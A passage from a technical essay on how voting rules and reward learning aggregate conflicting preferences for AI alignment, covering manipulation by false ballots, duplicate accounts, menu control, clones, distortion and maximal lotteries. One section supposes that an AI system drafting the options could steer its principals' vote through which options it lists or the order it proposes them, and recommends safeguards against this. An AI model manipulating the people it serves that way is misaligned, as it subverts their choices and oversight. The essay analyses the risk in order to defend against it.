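Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to how disagreement affects the fit. When voters are split on a comparison, a large gap in reward worsens the fit whichever option it favors, so disagreements limit how large the rewards can become. Within that limit, the fit mainly reflects comparisons that are common in the data or involve large differences in features. A unanimous preference can therefore be reversed if it is rare in the data or involves a small difference in features.

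Changing the data can therefore help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, with a weighted-sum reward and some further assumptions, loss-based training respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences are equally large. Real datasets are far from this even, but developers could bring them closer by choosing which responses to compare or by giving some comparisons more weight. With perfectly even data, the trained reward function can still contradict majorities that form a consistent ranking.

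## Steering the result through ballots or through the menu

So far, the 27 voters have reported their real preferences and the list of four policies has stayed the same. But one or two false ballots are enough to change the winner under any of the three rules, and whoever lists the policies can make any of the four win without changing any voter's preferences.

### Misreporting a ranking

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that if a voting rule always picks a single winner, and at least three alternatives can win, then either the rule is a dictatorship or some voter in some election can get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

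Ranked pairs elects d from the 27 honest ballots. The five voters with the ballot bdac prefer b. If two of them report bcda instead, moving c from last place to second, only two margins change. The margin of c over d rises from 7 to 11, and the margin of a over c falls from 11 to 7.

| Majority | Margin after the two false ballots | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| b over c | 13 | lock |
| c over d | 11 | lock |
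| d over a | 9 | lock |
| a over c | 7 | skip, because c over d and d over a already put c above a |
| a over b | 5 | skip, because a chain from b to a is already locked |
| b over d | 3 | lock |

The result is bcda, so the two voters get their first choice instead of their second by promoting c, the policy they like least. Promoting c helps b because the majority for c over d is a link in b's chain to a, and it doesn't put b at risk because b beats c 20–7.

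If two of the dabc voters learn of the plan, they can respond by reporting adbc, which reduces the margin of d over a to 5. Ranked pairs then locks a over c and c over d before it reaches d over a, and a wins. Those two voters prefer a to b, so they also benefit from casting false ballots.

Similar opportunities exist under the other rules, including the Borda count, which ordinary RLHF approximates.

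| Rule | Honest winner | Who misreports | False ballot | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | a | one bcda voter | bdca | d, the voter's third choice instead of the last |
| Ranked pairs | d | two bdac voters | bcda | b, their first choice instead of their second |
| Schulze | b | both cdab voters | dcab | d, their second choice instead of their last |
| Borda | b | two abcd voters | acdb | a, their first choice instead of their second |

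Paid raters who compare chatbot answers have little reason to try to steer the result, but people who rank policies for a system they all have to share have much more.

### How hard it is to find a false ballot that works

Some theorists have hoped that voters who want to manipulate an election would find it too hard to compute a ballot that works. Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues (2024) collect the known results in *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections*. They assume that the manipulators know every other ballot.

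| Aim of the false ballots | Schulze | Ranked pairs, with a fixed order for ties |
|---|---|---|
| Make a chosen alternative win | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Stop an alternative from winning | polynomial time | NP-complete |

Lirong Xia and colleagues proved in 2009 that finding ballots that make a chosen alternative win is computationally hard under ranked pairs. David Parkes and Xia showed in 2012 that finding ballots that stop an alternative from winning is also hard under ranked pairs. They also showed that a single voter can quickly find a successful ballot under Schulze's method if one exists, but left open whether a group of voters could do the same under that method.

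*Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2013) proves that a group of voters can compute in polynomial time how to manipulate a Schulze election. It also shows that if the group can make an alternative win or tie for first, it can do so with every member casting the same ballot. To construct that ballot, take any successful set of ballots and trace the strongest paths from the chosen alternative to all the others. The common ballot keeps the order of alternatives along each path, so none of the paths gets weaker. *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (2018) extends the polynomial-time result to voters with different weights, for any number of alternatives.

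A developer who is still collecting rankings can use the same algorithm to check whether the missing voters could still change the winner, by treating them as manipulators. If they couldn't, it is safe to stop collecting.

The hardness of manipulating ranked pairs gives little protection in practice, because NP-completeness describes the worst case as the menu grows. A voter ranking four policies has only 24 possible ballots and can try them all. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) gives algorithms that run in polynomial time under both rules for any fixed number of alternatives, even with many voters. Under Kemeny's rule, predicting the effect of one false ballot can be NP-hard, but a manipulator can do it whenever the menu is small enough for the developer to count the votes.

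### Learning to manipulate with little information

Lack of information is a more realistic obstacle, since voters seldom know all the other ballots. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) tested how much this limits manipulation. The study trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to cast one ranked ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network received its own voter's utilities and partial information about the election, such as the first-place totals or which candidate beats which. Its score was the average gain over an honest ballot, as a share of the gap between the voter's best and worst outcomes.

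In two of the three models used to generate elections, large enough networks learned to manipulate all eight voting methods in the study profitably when given only which candidate the majority preferred in each pair. This included Nanson's method, for which manipulation is NP-hard. Adding the exact margins seldom helped much more. Borda was very easy to exploit, while minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant overall. In the third model, which represents voters and candidates as points on a plane, even the best networks could not profitably manipulate minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle.

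Holliday and colleagues did not test Kemeny's rule, Schulze's method or ranked pairs. With three candidates and no equal margins, all three rules elect the minimax winner, so the minimax results are probably a fair guide. With more candidates, the results for Split Cycle may not carry over to ranked pairs and Schulze's method, even though both always choose one of its winners. Stable Voting also always chooses a Split Cycle winner, yet it was noticeably easier to manipulate with 10 voters than with 11. With an even number of voters, pairs can tie, and one ballot then has more influence.

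These networks were tiny compared with current AI systems. If people let AI agents vote for them, the agents could search with almost no effort for false ballots that get those people a better result, and many might do so at once. It is unknown how well the rules would resist this manipulation, because the experiments had only one manipulator per election.

### Voting under several names

In an online vote, a person may be able to steer the result without misreporting their preferences, by casting the same honest ballot twice. Conitzer and colleagues point out that false-name-proofness, meaning that nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts, matters for votes over the internet but not for a show of hands in a meeting.

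None of the three rules has this property. If one dabc voter in the 27-voter election votes the same way again from a second account, Kemeny's winner changes from a to d. Two extra dabc ballots change Schulze's winner from b to d, and two extra abcd ballots change the ranked pairs winner from d to a.

No completion rule can do better in general. Someone with more accounts than there are other voters can put the same alternative first on more than half the ballots, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Protection has to come from checking identities or controlling which accounts rank which items. Small juries need this protection most. With OpenAssistant's three rankings per set of replies, a person who controlled two of the three accounts would have decided the entire merged ranking.

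### Choosing the menu

A person who controls the list of alternatives can influence the result more than any small group of voters can, for example by shortening the list before the 27 people vote.

| Menu | Winner under all three rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | a beats both rivals |
| b, c, d | b | b beats both rivals |
| a, b, d | d | the rules drop b over d, the weakest majority in the cycle |
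| a, c, d | d | the rules drop c over d |
| c, d | c | c wins 17–10 |

Any of the four policies can win, even c. All three rules agree on every one of these menus, so the choice of rule gives no protection against steering the result through the menu.

Maushagen and colleagues report that finding which options to add or delete to make a chosen alternative win is NP-complete under both ranked pairs and Schulze's method. But someone with ten possible options has only about 1,000 menus to check.

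Adding options is harder for voters to notice than removing them. The simplest options to add are clones and dominated options. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method give full protection only against exact clones, which every voter ranks next to each other. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) shows that this protection can fail even when almost every voter ranks two options next to each other.

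In his example with 1,000 voters, both rules elect c from the menu a, c and d, where c beats a by 504 to 496. Someone then adds b, which 987 of the voters rank immediately below a. The other 13 rank something between a and b, and ten of them rank b first, c second and a third. Because of those ten, b beats c by 506 to 494. The weakest margin in the chain from a through b to c is 12, which is larger than c's direct margin of 8 over a. So a wins, and its supporters have gained by adding a slightly worse version of it to the menu.

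Delemazure proves that this kind of failure can occur with four or more alternatives, however few voters separate the near-copies. But it takes an unusual election, because if the number of voters is odd and the Smith set has at most three members, one of the two near-copies can always be removed without changing whether the pair or some particular other option wins. In real ballots, Delemazure found that the closer two options were to exact clones, the less often removing one changed the result, especially under rules that are independent of exact clones. His data included 2,581 sets of rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, where the statements were often alike because a model had written them all from the same opinions.

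### When a model's samples crowd together

A language model that writes the candidate responses can tilt a vote without anyone intending it. Halpern and colleagues explain that its samples tend to cluster around a few typical answers, and that the number of variants of each answer in the comparison set depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people want.

Ordinary reward learning is sensitive to those numbers. For the 27 voters, it gives the highest reward to b, the Borda winner. Suppose the set also includes a copy of option a that raters cannot tell from the original, so they split evenly between the two.

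| Policy | Votes gained against the copy of a | New Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| d | 18 | 58 |
| a | 13.5 | 57.5 |
| b | 11 | 57 |
| c | 8 | 40 |

The highest reward now goes to d. Most people prefer d to a, and the copy makes that comparison count twice.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method has this flaw even with unlimited data. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the rewards by as little as we like. Their remedy gives each response x a weight w(x), equal to the share of all possible responses that are nearer to x than to any other response in the set. The fit then multiplies the term for each comparison by both weights:

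w(x) × w(y) × (share of raters who prefer x to y) × log P(x over y)

It also weights the usual penalty on large rewards. Near-copies divide a region between them, so together they count about as much as a single response did. In the example above, if a and its copy share a's weight equally, b ranks first again.

Two nearly identical responses need not share their weight equally. Procaccia and colleagues place three responses at corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a fourth response very close to one of the two weighted 0.375, the new response gets 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone. By the theorem, this increase shrinks to zero as the two responses get closer.

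They also ran a small test with AI-written answers to the prompt "Describe Paris", using a language model to simulate three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, adding the near-copies moved the highest average reward from romance to art, while the weighted method's rewards hardly changed. The test shows that the problem can arise with real text, but one prompt with simulated raters can't show how common it is. The theory also assumes many comparisons of each pair, while in practice raters often see a response only once.

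The remedy depends on how the developer measures similarity. Procaccia and colleagues turn each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and assume that responses with similar numbers have similar value to every rater. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for the chosen embedding, distance and space of possible responses. I think this is a serious limitation, because two medical answers that differ by the word "not" may have similar embeddings even though one is safe and the other is dangerous. The weights can also create a new way to manipulate the result, because someone who submits a response unlike any other gives it a large weight.

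### When the AI system drafts the options

Suppose an AI system writes the policies its principals will rank. The guarantees in this part are published theorems, but I am inferring that they apply to such a system.

The choice of rule limits what the system can gain by adding options to the list. If the system can produce hundreds of drafts and the group needs only a winner, River is the safest choice because it protects against both exact copies and dominated options. Döring and colleagues point out that dominated options are easy to make. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method protect only against exact copies, and Kemeny's rule protects against neither.

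No voting rule limits which options the system leaves off the menu. The system can list its preferred policy beside options that people like less, and that policy will then win under any completion rule. If it can predict people's rankings, as the Habermas Machine does, it could also test menus in advance. A system that drafts 16 options and shows four has only 1,820 menus to check. Even without a plan to mislead anyone, a system trained on how often the group approved the winner might learn to offer one attractive option and several poor ones.

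Drafting in rounds also lets the system influence the result through the order of the proposals. In 1976, Richard McKelvey modeled policies as points in a space with at least two dimensions, where each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal. He proved that unless some point beats or ties every other, which is rare, a person who controls the order of the proposals can lead the group from any point to any other, with each proposal beating the one before in a majority vote.

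Three voters are enough to show how this works. The first coordinate is how cautious an assistant is and the second is how formal it is, with negative numbers meaning less than usual. The voters' ideals are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3). The table gives each voter's distance from the current policy.

| Policy | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Who prefers it to the previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
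| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.00 | |
| (2, −0.9) | 2.19 | 2.19 | 3.90 | voters 1 and 2 |
| (−1.5, 1.4) | 2.05 | 5.68 | 3.85 | voters 1 and 3 |
| (4.7, 5.5) | 7.23 | 5.54 | 3.68 | voters 2 and 3 |

A majority approves every step, yet all three voters prefer the first policy to the last. Each proposal makes two voters slightly better off and usually makes the third much worse off. An AI system that proposes one revision at a time, and asks only whether the group prefers it to the current version, could take a group along such a path. It would need a rough estimate of each person's preferences, and the voters would have to vote honestly without looking ahead.

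A completion rule helps here if all the earlier versions stay on the ballot. In a single vote on these four policies, the last one would lose under Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs, Schulze's method and River, because everyone prefers the first. McKelvey's theorem is about a series of two-way votes, so it does not show that a drafter could make any policy win a single vote like this. But it suggests that when policies differ in several ways, a drafter can usually find a new proposal that beats the current one.

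The most useful safeguard is therefore to let the principals add options and to keep the existing policy on every ballot. The system then can't steer the result by leaving options out, if the principals think of the missing ones. The principals can also nominate strategically, but under River their copies and dominated options would do no more harm than the system's.

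## From a ranking to something an AI can optimize

Suppose that the menu is fair, the 27 ballots are honest and the group accepts Kemeny's ranking, abcd. A system that only has to pick one of the four policies, and is certain to succeed in carrying it out, needs only this ranking. But most AI systems take actions that sometimes fail, have to trade gains in one place against losses in another, and come across options that nobody has ranked. An optimizer uses numbers to handle such choices, and a ranking gives only the order of the options.

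### When an action might fail

Suppose policy a needs a regulator's approval. If the system applies, the group has an even chance of getting a or c. The system could instead adopt b, which needs no approval. The ranking abcd puts b between a and c, which doesn't settle whether the system should apply.

The standard approach, expected-utility maximization, gives each outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. Both sets of numbers below fit the ranking abcd, but they lead to opposite actions.

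| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a | 10 | 10 |
| Value of b | 9 | 3 |
| Value of c | 2 | 2 |
| Value of d | 0 | 0 |
| Applying (half a, half c) | 6 | 6 |
| Better action | adopt b | apply |

With the first set, applying is worthwhile only if the chance of approval is above 7/8, but with the second, 1/8 is enough. Values that can support such decisions are called cardinal because the relative sizes of the gaps between them matter, while a ranking is only ordinal. A developer could score the four places 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the two actions would then tie only because b is one place from a and one place from c, regardless of how the voters feel about risk.

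The original ballots don't settle the question either. Eleven voters rank b above both a and c, so they want b. Seven rank both a and c above b, so they want the system to apply. The other nine rank b between a and c, so they could favor either action. A vote between the two actions could go 20–7 for adopting b or 16–11 for applying. The group could hold that vote, but would need another whenever the odds changed.

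This gap exists even with only one voter. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider a developer choosing between two models. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has slightly better wording on two others. B wins on more prompts, but the developer may care far more about the medical error. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which response is better on each prompt can always find the model the developer likes best. Training still makes such trade-offs. In one run they tracked, the average loss fell while the loss on 27% of the validation prompts rose.

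### What Harsanyi's theorem needs

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 what a group's values have to look like if the group is to handle risk consistently. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use his theorem to justify giving an AI system a weighted sum of people's utilities as its objective. Suppose that each member's preferences over risky prospects satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory, that the group's do too, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Then, apart from a constant, the group's utility has the form

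U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

where uᵢ is member i's utility and wᵢ is that member's weight.

To use this formula, a system needs each member's cardinal utilities and a weight for each member. Ranked ballots contain neither, and the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Even with equal weights, the group has to decide how to compare one person's utility scale with another's, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten gives them ten times the influence without changing their own choices.

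Even when everyone's utilities are on a common scale, the ballots don't determine which option has the highest total. Suppose each voter's utilities run from 0 for their last choice to 1 for their first. The abcd voters give both b and c values close to 1, the acdb and bcda voters give c a value close to 1, and all other values below first place are close to 0. Then c has the highest total, about 17, compared with 15 for b, 9 for a and 5 for d. None of the three completion rules places c higher than third. Other utilities that fit the same ballots would put a, b or d first.

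Some people reject the theorem's premises. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that when two people equally deserve an indivisible good, a group may reasonably prefer tossing a coin to giving it to one of them outright. A weighted sum that gives both outcomes the same value cannot express that preference. But a developer who rejects Harsanyi's premises still needs a way to choose under risk, and abcd doesn't provide one.

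### How much welfare can be lost

If the aim is a high total of individual utilities, we can ask how badly a rule that sees only rankings can do. The distortion of a rule is the largest possible value of

(total utility of the best alternative) / (total utility of the rule's winner)

over all elections and all utilities that fit the ballots. A distortion of 3 means that the winner always provides at least a third of the best possible total. The answer depends heavily on which utilities are allowed.

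The oldest approach assumes that each voter's utilities are nonnegative and add up to 1. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that, under this assumption, the Borda count and every rule that always elects Condorcet winners, including Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method, have infinite distortion. Suppose three voters cast the ballots axbc, bxca and cxab. Then x beats each rival by 2 to 1, so every completion rule elects it, but if each voter cares only about their first choice, x is worth nothing to anyone. Up to a constant factor, the best rule that doesn't use chance is plurality, which elects the alternative with the most first places. Few voting theorists would recommend plurality, so this result may be more a reason to doubt the measure than to doubt the rules.

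Another approach places voters and alternatives at points in a space and treats an alternative as worse for a voter the farther away it is, so distortion compares total distances. Suppose a majority prefers x to y, and pair each voter who prefers y with a different voter who prefers x. The second voter is at least as close to x as to y, so the distance from x to y is at most twice that voter's distance to y. The first voter's distance to x is therefore at most their own distance to y plus twice the second voter's distance to y. Adding these distances over all voters shows that the total distance to x is at most 3 times the total distance to y. A Condorcet winner beats every other alternative by a majority, so its total distance is always within a factor of 3 of the smallest.

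Cycles weaken this guarantee, because the winner may be connected to the best alternative only by a chain of majorities. Kempe (2019) proved in *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality* that the distortion of both ranked pairs and Schulze's method grows in proportion to the square root of the number of alternatives. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports that ranked pairs still achieves 3 with at most four alternatives. Kempe's result on chains also bounds the distortion of Kemeny's rule. Every alternative in a Kemeny ranking beats or ties the next one, so with m alternatives the distortion is at most 2m − 1, though the true figure may be much lower.

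For our 27 voters, the two approaches favor different policies.

| Winner | Worst case if each voter's utilities add up to 1 | Guarantee if utilities are distances |
|---|---|---|
| a (Kemeny) | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| b (Schulze) | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| d (ranked pairs) | 11.4 | 3 |

The first column penalizes d because only five voters rank it first. In the second column, d has the best guarantee, though the figures for a and b are upper limits that closer analysis might lower. To choose a rule by its distortion, a developer would first have to know what the voters' utilities are like, and the ballots don't contain that information.

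### Noisy choices carry some information

Gölz and colleagues use a third model, which is closer to how developers collect feedback. Each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with β times that person's utility in place of the reward. The number β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If β is 5, a person who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 99% of the time, but a person who values x at 0.1 and y at 0 picks x only 62% of the time. Weak preferences produce more mixed answers than strong ones, so the vote totals contain some information about how strong people's preferences are.

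That information is incomplete. Suppose that 20% of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while 80% value that response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. If β is 5, every comparison splits almost exactly evenly, and small adjustments make it exactly even. No method that sees one comparison per person can then tell which response is special, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with many responses, no such method can guarantee a distortion below

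D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.53 when β is 5 and close to β/2 when β is large.

Their analysis also implies that if x wins at least half its comparisons with y, the average utility of y is at most D times that of x. Kemeny, Schulze and Ranked Pairs all choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, so with enough voters they achieve the best possible guarantee in that case. In a cycle, this argument gives a much weaker guarantee, because each link in the chain from the winner to the best alternative multiplies the bound by D.

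Gölz and colleagues showed only that the distortion of Borda, the rule behind ordinary RLHF, lies between roughly β and a multiple of β². In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) lowered the upper bound to 2D and proved the same bound for Copeland's rule. They also proved that any rule that uses only rounded margins and no randomness has a distortion of at least about 0.625β when β is large. This result applies to Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method if the program rounds the margins to a fixed precision. Maximal lotteries, which use randomness, have a distortion of exactly D.

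RLHF can do far worse when developers penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, as they usually do. Suppose the starting model almost never produces the best response, c, so training mainly shifts probability between a and b. If most comparisons involved c, the reward function may fit those well but get the order of a and b wrong. Gölz and colleagues show that the resulting distortion can grow exponentially with β.

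All the guarantees in this model weaken as people become more consistent, because D grows with β. A perfectly consistent voter always gives the same answer, however weak their preference.

A developer can instead ask how strongly people prefer one response to another. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay for the better of two responses and collected about 25,000 answers. Asking for an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer than asking which response was better. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. But the payments were hypothetical, and the researchers divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable. For a group with conflicting interests, that division would be a substantive decision about Harsanyi's weights, because it assumes everyone's preferences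 are equally strong overall.

Ordinary comparisons can also reveal more when each person makes more than one. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two per person can be enough to tell them apart, under fairly mild assumptions about what people's preferences depend on.

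### When the system finds new options

Cardinal values for a, b, c and d would still not cover any policy the system discovers later. Adding a new policy to the ballot can also change the order of the original policies, since no completion rule satisfies Arrow's independence condition. The table shows what happens when the 27 voters start by ranking only three of the policies and the fourth is added later. With only three policies, all the rules agree.

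| Late arrival | Order of the others before | Kemeny, after | Ranked pairs, after | Schulze, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | bcd | bcd | dbc | bdc |
| b | dac | acd | dac | dac |
| c | dab | abd | dab | bda |
| d | abc | abc | abc | bac |

Under each rule, at least one arrival reorders the old policies, although no voter has changed their mind about them.

Suppose the system reapplies Kemeny's rule before each decision. It has found options a, b and d, and starts to carry out d. Then it finds c. The new ranking is abcd, so the system switches from d to a, although 18 of the 27 voters prefer d to a. If c later becomes unavailable, the system returns to d. Each switch may use up the group's time and money, and the same switch could happen repeatedly.

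Ranking the policies only once avoids these reversals but leaves no way to add new policies. The simplest fix is to keep the current policy until a majority prefers a new one, but the result then depends on the order in which the policies are discovered. If they are discovered in the order a, b, c, d, the group ends with d. The order a, d, b, c leads to b, and b, d, a, c leads to a. The order a, b, d, c leads to c, although 20 of the 27 voters prefer b to c.

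Distortion is a more serious problem when the group cannot reverse its decisions. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, study a group that sees options one at a time and cannot return to one it has rejected. In their worst case, half of the voters who ranked the current winner first prefer each new option, and everyone else ranks the new option last. Whether or not the rule switches, the number of voters who rank its choice first halves each time, until only one is left. If each voter's utilities add up to 1, the worst-case distortion of any rule that doesn't use chance can therefore grow with the number of voters as well as the number of options. With 16 voters and six options, it is at least 62. The loss is much smaller if utilities are distances. With three options, the lowest distortion a rule can guarantee rises from 3 to about 3.6.

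A compromise would be to rank again only at fixed times, and to switch only if a majority prefers the new winner to the current policy. This would prevent the move from d to a. Reversals could still happen because the majorities form cycles, but they would be less frequent, and most voters would support each one.

New alternatives can appear without any new discovery when a reward model learns to tell existing responses apart, and this may reveal disagreements that a less detailed model had hidden. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses in a cycle, each preferred to the next by two-thirds of people. A model that can't distinguish two of them has to give both the same reward, even though two-thirds of people prefer one to the other. A model that can distinguish all three still can't fit the cycle,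 because no reward function can. They show that the error from failing to distinguish responses shrinks as the model makes finer distinctions, while the error from cycles can grow. In their experiments, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

### Narrow results under strong optimization

Kemeny's rule ranks abcd above dabc by a single disagreement out of 162, and one changed ballot could reverse that order. An optimizer can turn this difference into a near-certain choice.

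The usual training objective rewards a model for high-scoring responses and penalizes it for moving away from its starting point. At the best solution, the probability of each response is proportional to

(its starting probability) × e^(t × reward)

where t measures how strongly training favors reward over staying put. Halpern and colleagues note that when t is large, small errors in merging people's preferences can have large effects on the final model. Suppose that a developer gives a and d equal starting probabilities and rewards that differ by 1/162. With t = 100, the model picks a about 1.9 times as often as d. With t = 1,000, it picks a about 480 times as often. The evidence for a is the same in both cases.

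Fitting a reward function to the merged ranking can magnify the difference before this stage begins. The merged data always rank a above d, so the standard loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, and only other features of the training limit that gap. The original ballots would have kept it small because they include 18 votes for d over a and nine for a over d.

If the voters are estimating a true ranking, the developer should pass the uncertainty on to the AI. A 46% chance that a is the best policy, against 32% for d, might justify a cheap trial of a but hardly an irreversible commitment. If the voters' interests conflict, these probabilities are unavailable. One fewer disagreement doesn't show that a does more good than d, so there is no basis for spending much of the group's money, or taking a serious risk, to get a instead of d.

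Reward training has the same problem when options are exactly tied. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that three options in a symmetrical cycle have equal Borda scores, but chance variation in training will probably give one a slightly higher reward. Further training then pushes the model toward that option. The paper proposes training the model to randomize among the options instead.

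### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over alternatives that no other distribution beats in expected margin. The expected margin between two lotteries is the average margin between an alternative drawn from one and an alternative drawn from the other. Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in detail in 1984. A maximal lottery is also an optimal strategy for either player in a game where two players each pick an alternative and the winner scores the margin. A computer can find one in polynomial time.

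For our 27 voters, the maximal lottery picks b with probability 9/17, d with probability 5/17 and a with probability 3/17, and never picks c. These three policies form a cycle in which a beats b by 5, b beats d by 3 and d beats a by 9. Each policy's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The table compares the lottery with every policy.

| Opponent | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Contribution of d | Expected margin |
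|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 9 × (−5) = −45 | 5 × 9 = 45 | 0 |
| b | 3 × 5 = 15 | 0 | 5 × (−3) = −15 | 0 |
| c | 3 × 11 = 33 | 9 × 13 = 117 | 5 × (−7) = −35 | 115/17 ≈ 6.8 |
| d | 3 × (−9) = −27 | 9 × 3 = 27 | 0 | 0 |

(The contributions add up to 17 times the expected margin.) No single policy beats the lottery. No other lottery can either, because the other lottery's expected margin is an average of the results for single policies.

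Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applies this idea to language models. A neural network learns to predict how often people prefer one response to another. The developers then train a model against a copy of itself or another model, and the goal for each is to produce the response that people are more likely to prefer. If the list of responses is fixed and there is no penalty for moving away from the initial model, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. The method doesn't give each response a single score, so it doesn't have to break the cycle.

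The welfare results favor this approach. Its distortion of D is the best possible in the setting studied by Gölz and colleagues, even when a penalty keeps the AI model near its starting point. If distances measure how dissatisfied people are with each alternative, a maximal lottery guarantees an expected distortion of at most 3 for any number of alternatives. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) reports that every earlier rule with a guarantee below 3 combined an exact or approximate maximal lottery with another rule.

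Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning also helps preserve minority preferences. They prove that, without ties, the equilibrium uses more than one response exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and then it uses at least three. Any protection for minorities is therefore a side effect of having no Condorcet winner. If 55 of 100 people have the same favorite response, it is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability, while the favorites of the other 45 get none.

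The welfare guarantee also covers the population as a whole, so it may leave some groups much worse off than others. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend it to many overlapping groups by letting the system use different lotteries for different people. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, their method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The system can't use different lotteries when everyone has to live under the same policy.

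### What a lottery costs the group

Randomness is easier to accept when a system makes many small decisions. If a model answers the same question for thousands of people, they will receive the three responses in roughly the right proportions, but a group that adopts one policy for ten years gets only one draw. The lottery is unbeaten before the draw, but whichever policy it picks, a majority will prefer another. If it picks a, which has an 18% chance, the group gets the same result as under Kemeny's rule, and the 18 people who prefer d have the same complaint. They also have to trust that the draw was fair. Because the lottery is a gamble, we can't tell from the ballots whether the voters would prefer it to getting b for certain.

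More support for an option can also lower its probability. Suppose one of the acdb voters moves d from third place to first. The margin of d over a rises from 9 to 11, and the lottery becomes 11/19 for b, 5/19 for d and 3/19 for a. This lowers d's chance from 29% to 26%. Under all three completion rules, extra support never makes a winner lose.

Adding an exact clone of an alternative doesn't change the other alternatives' chances, but Halpern and colleagues note that an approximate clone can change the lottery however close the copy is. Suppose that 1,001 voters prefer a to b by 501 to 500, so a gets all the probability. Someone adds a′, which all but one voter ranks next to a. The remaining voter ranks b between them, so b beats a′ by 501 to 500. If 505 voters prefer a′ to a, b now gets a probability of 9/11, and a and a′ get 1/11 each. This is a serious weakness when the alternatives are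 a language model's responses, because responses to the same prompt are often nearly alike.

A maximal lottery doesn't produce a ranking, and its probabilities can't be used as one. If lawyers rule out b in the 27-voter election, the system has to compute a new lottery rather than divide b's probability between d and a. The new lottery gives d 11/27, c 9/27 and a 7/27, so c's chance rises from zero to one in three. Adding an option can also raise the chance of an existing one. When the menu contains only a and b, a wins for certain, but adding d raises b's chance from zero to 9/17. This matters for a group that can't return to rejected options, since it may have discarded b before d arrives. Ghasemi and colleagues show how such a group can still follow some randomized rules, but their method requires that a new option never raise the chance of an old one. A system that needs a list of fallbacks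 still has to get it from a completion rule.

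## Whether a resolved ranking speaks for the group

A developer who adopts policy b because Schulze's method picked it might tell the 27 voters that b is what the group wants. With another completion rule, the developer could have said the same about a or d. The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that such statements are never justified. Riker's target was populism, the view that voting discovers a will of the people, which governments should then carry out. As Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, explains it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

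1. Reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots.
2. Nothing in the ballots shows which of these rules is right.
3. The winner therefore depends on the rule as much as on the voters, and nobody can call it the people's will.

Riker called such results arbitrary because another rule can produce a different, equally plausible result from the same preferences, even if the winner under each rule follows predictably from the ballots. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, quotes Riker's verdict that populism fails "merely because it is empty".

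The argument concerns preferences. If the voters are estimating a true ranking, a model of their errors can favor one rule, as Condorcet's model favors Kemeny's. For 27 people with conflicting interests, the first premise clearly holds:

| Winner | Rules that elect it |
|---|---|
| a | Kemeny, instant runoff, a runoff between the two policies with the most first places |
| b | Schulze, River, minimax, Borda, most first places |
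| d | ranked pairs, Coombs (repeatedly eliminate the policy with the most last places) |

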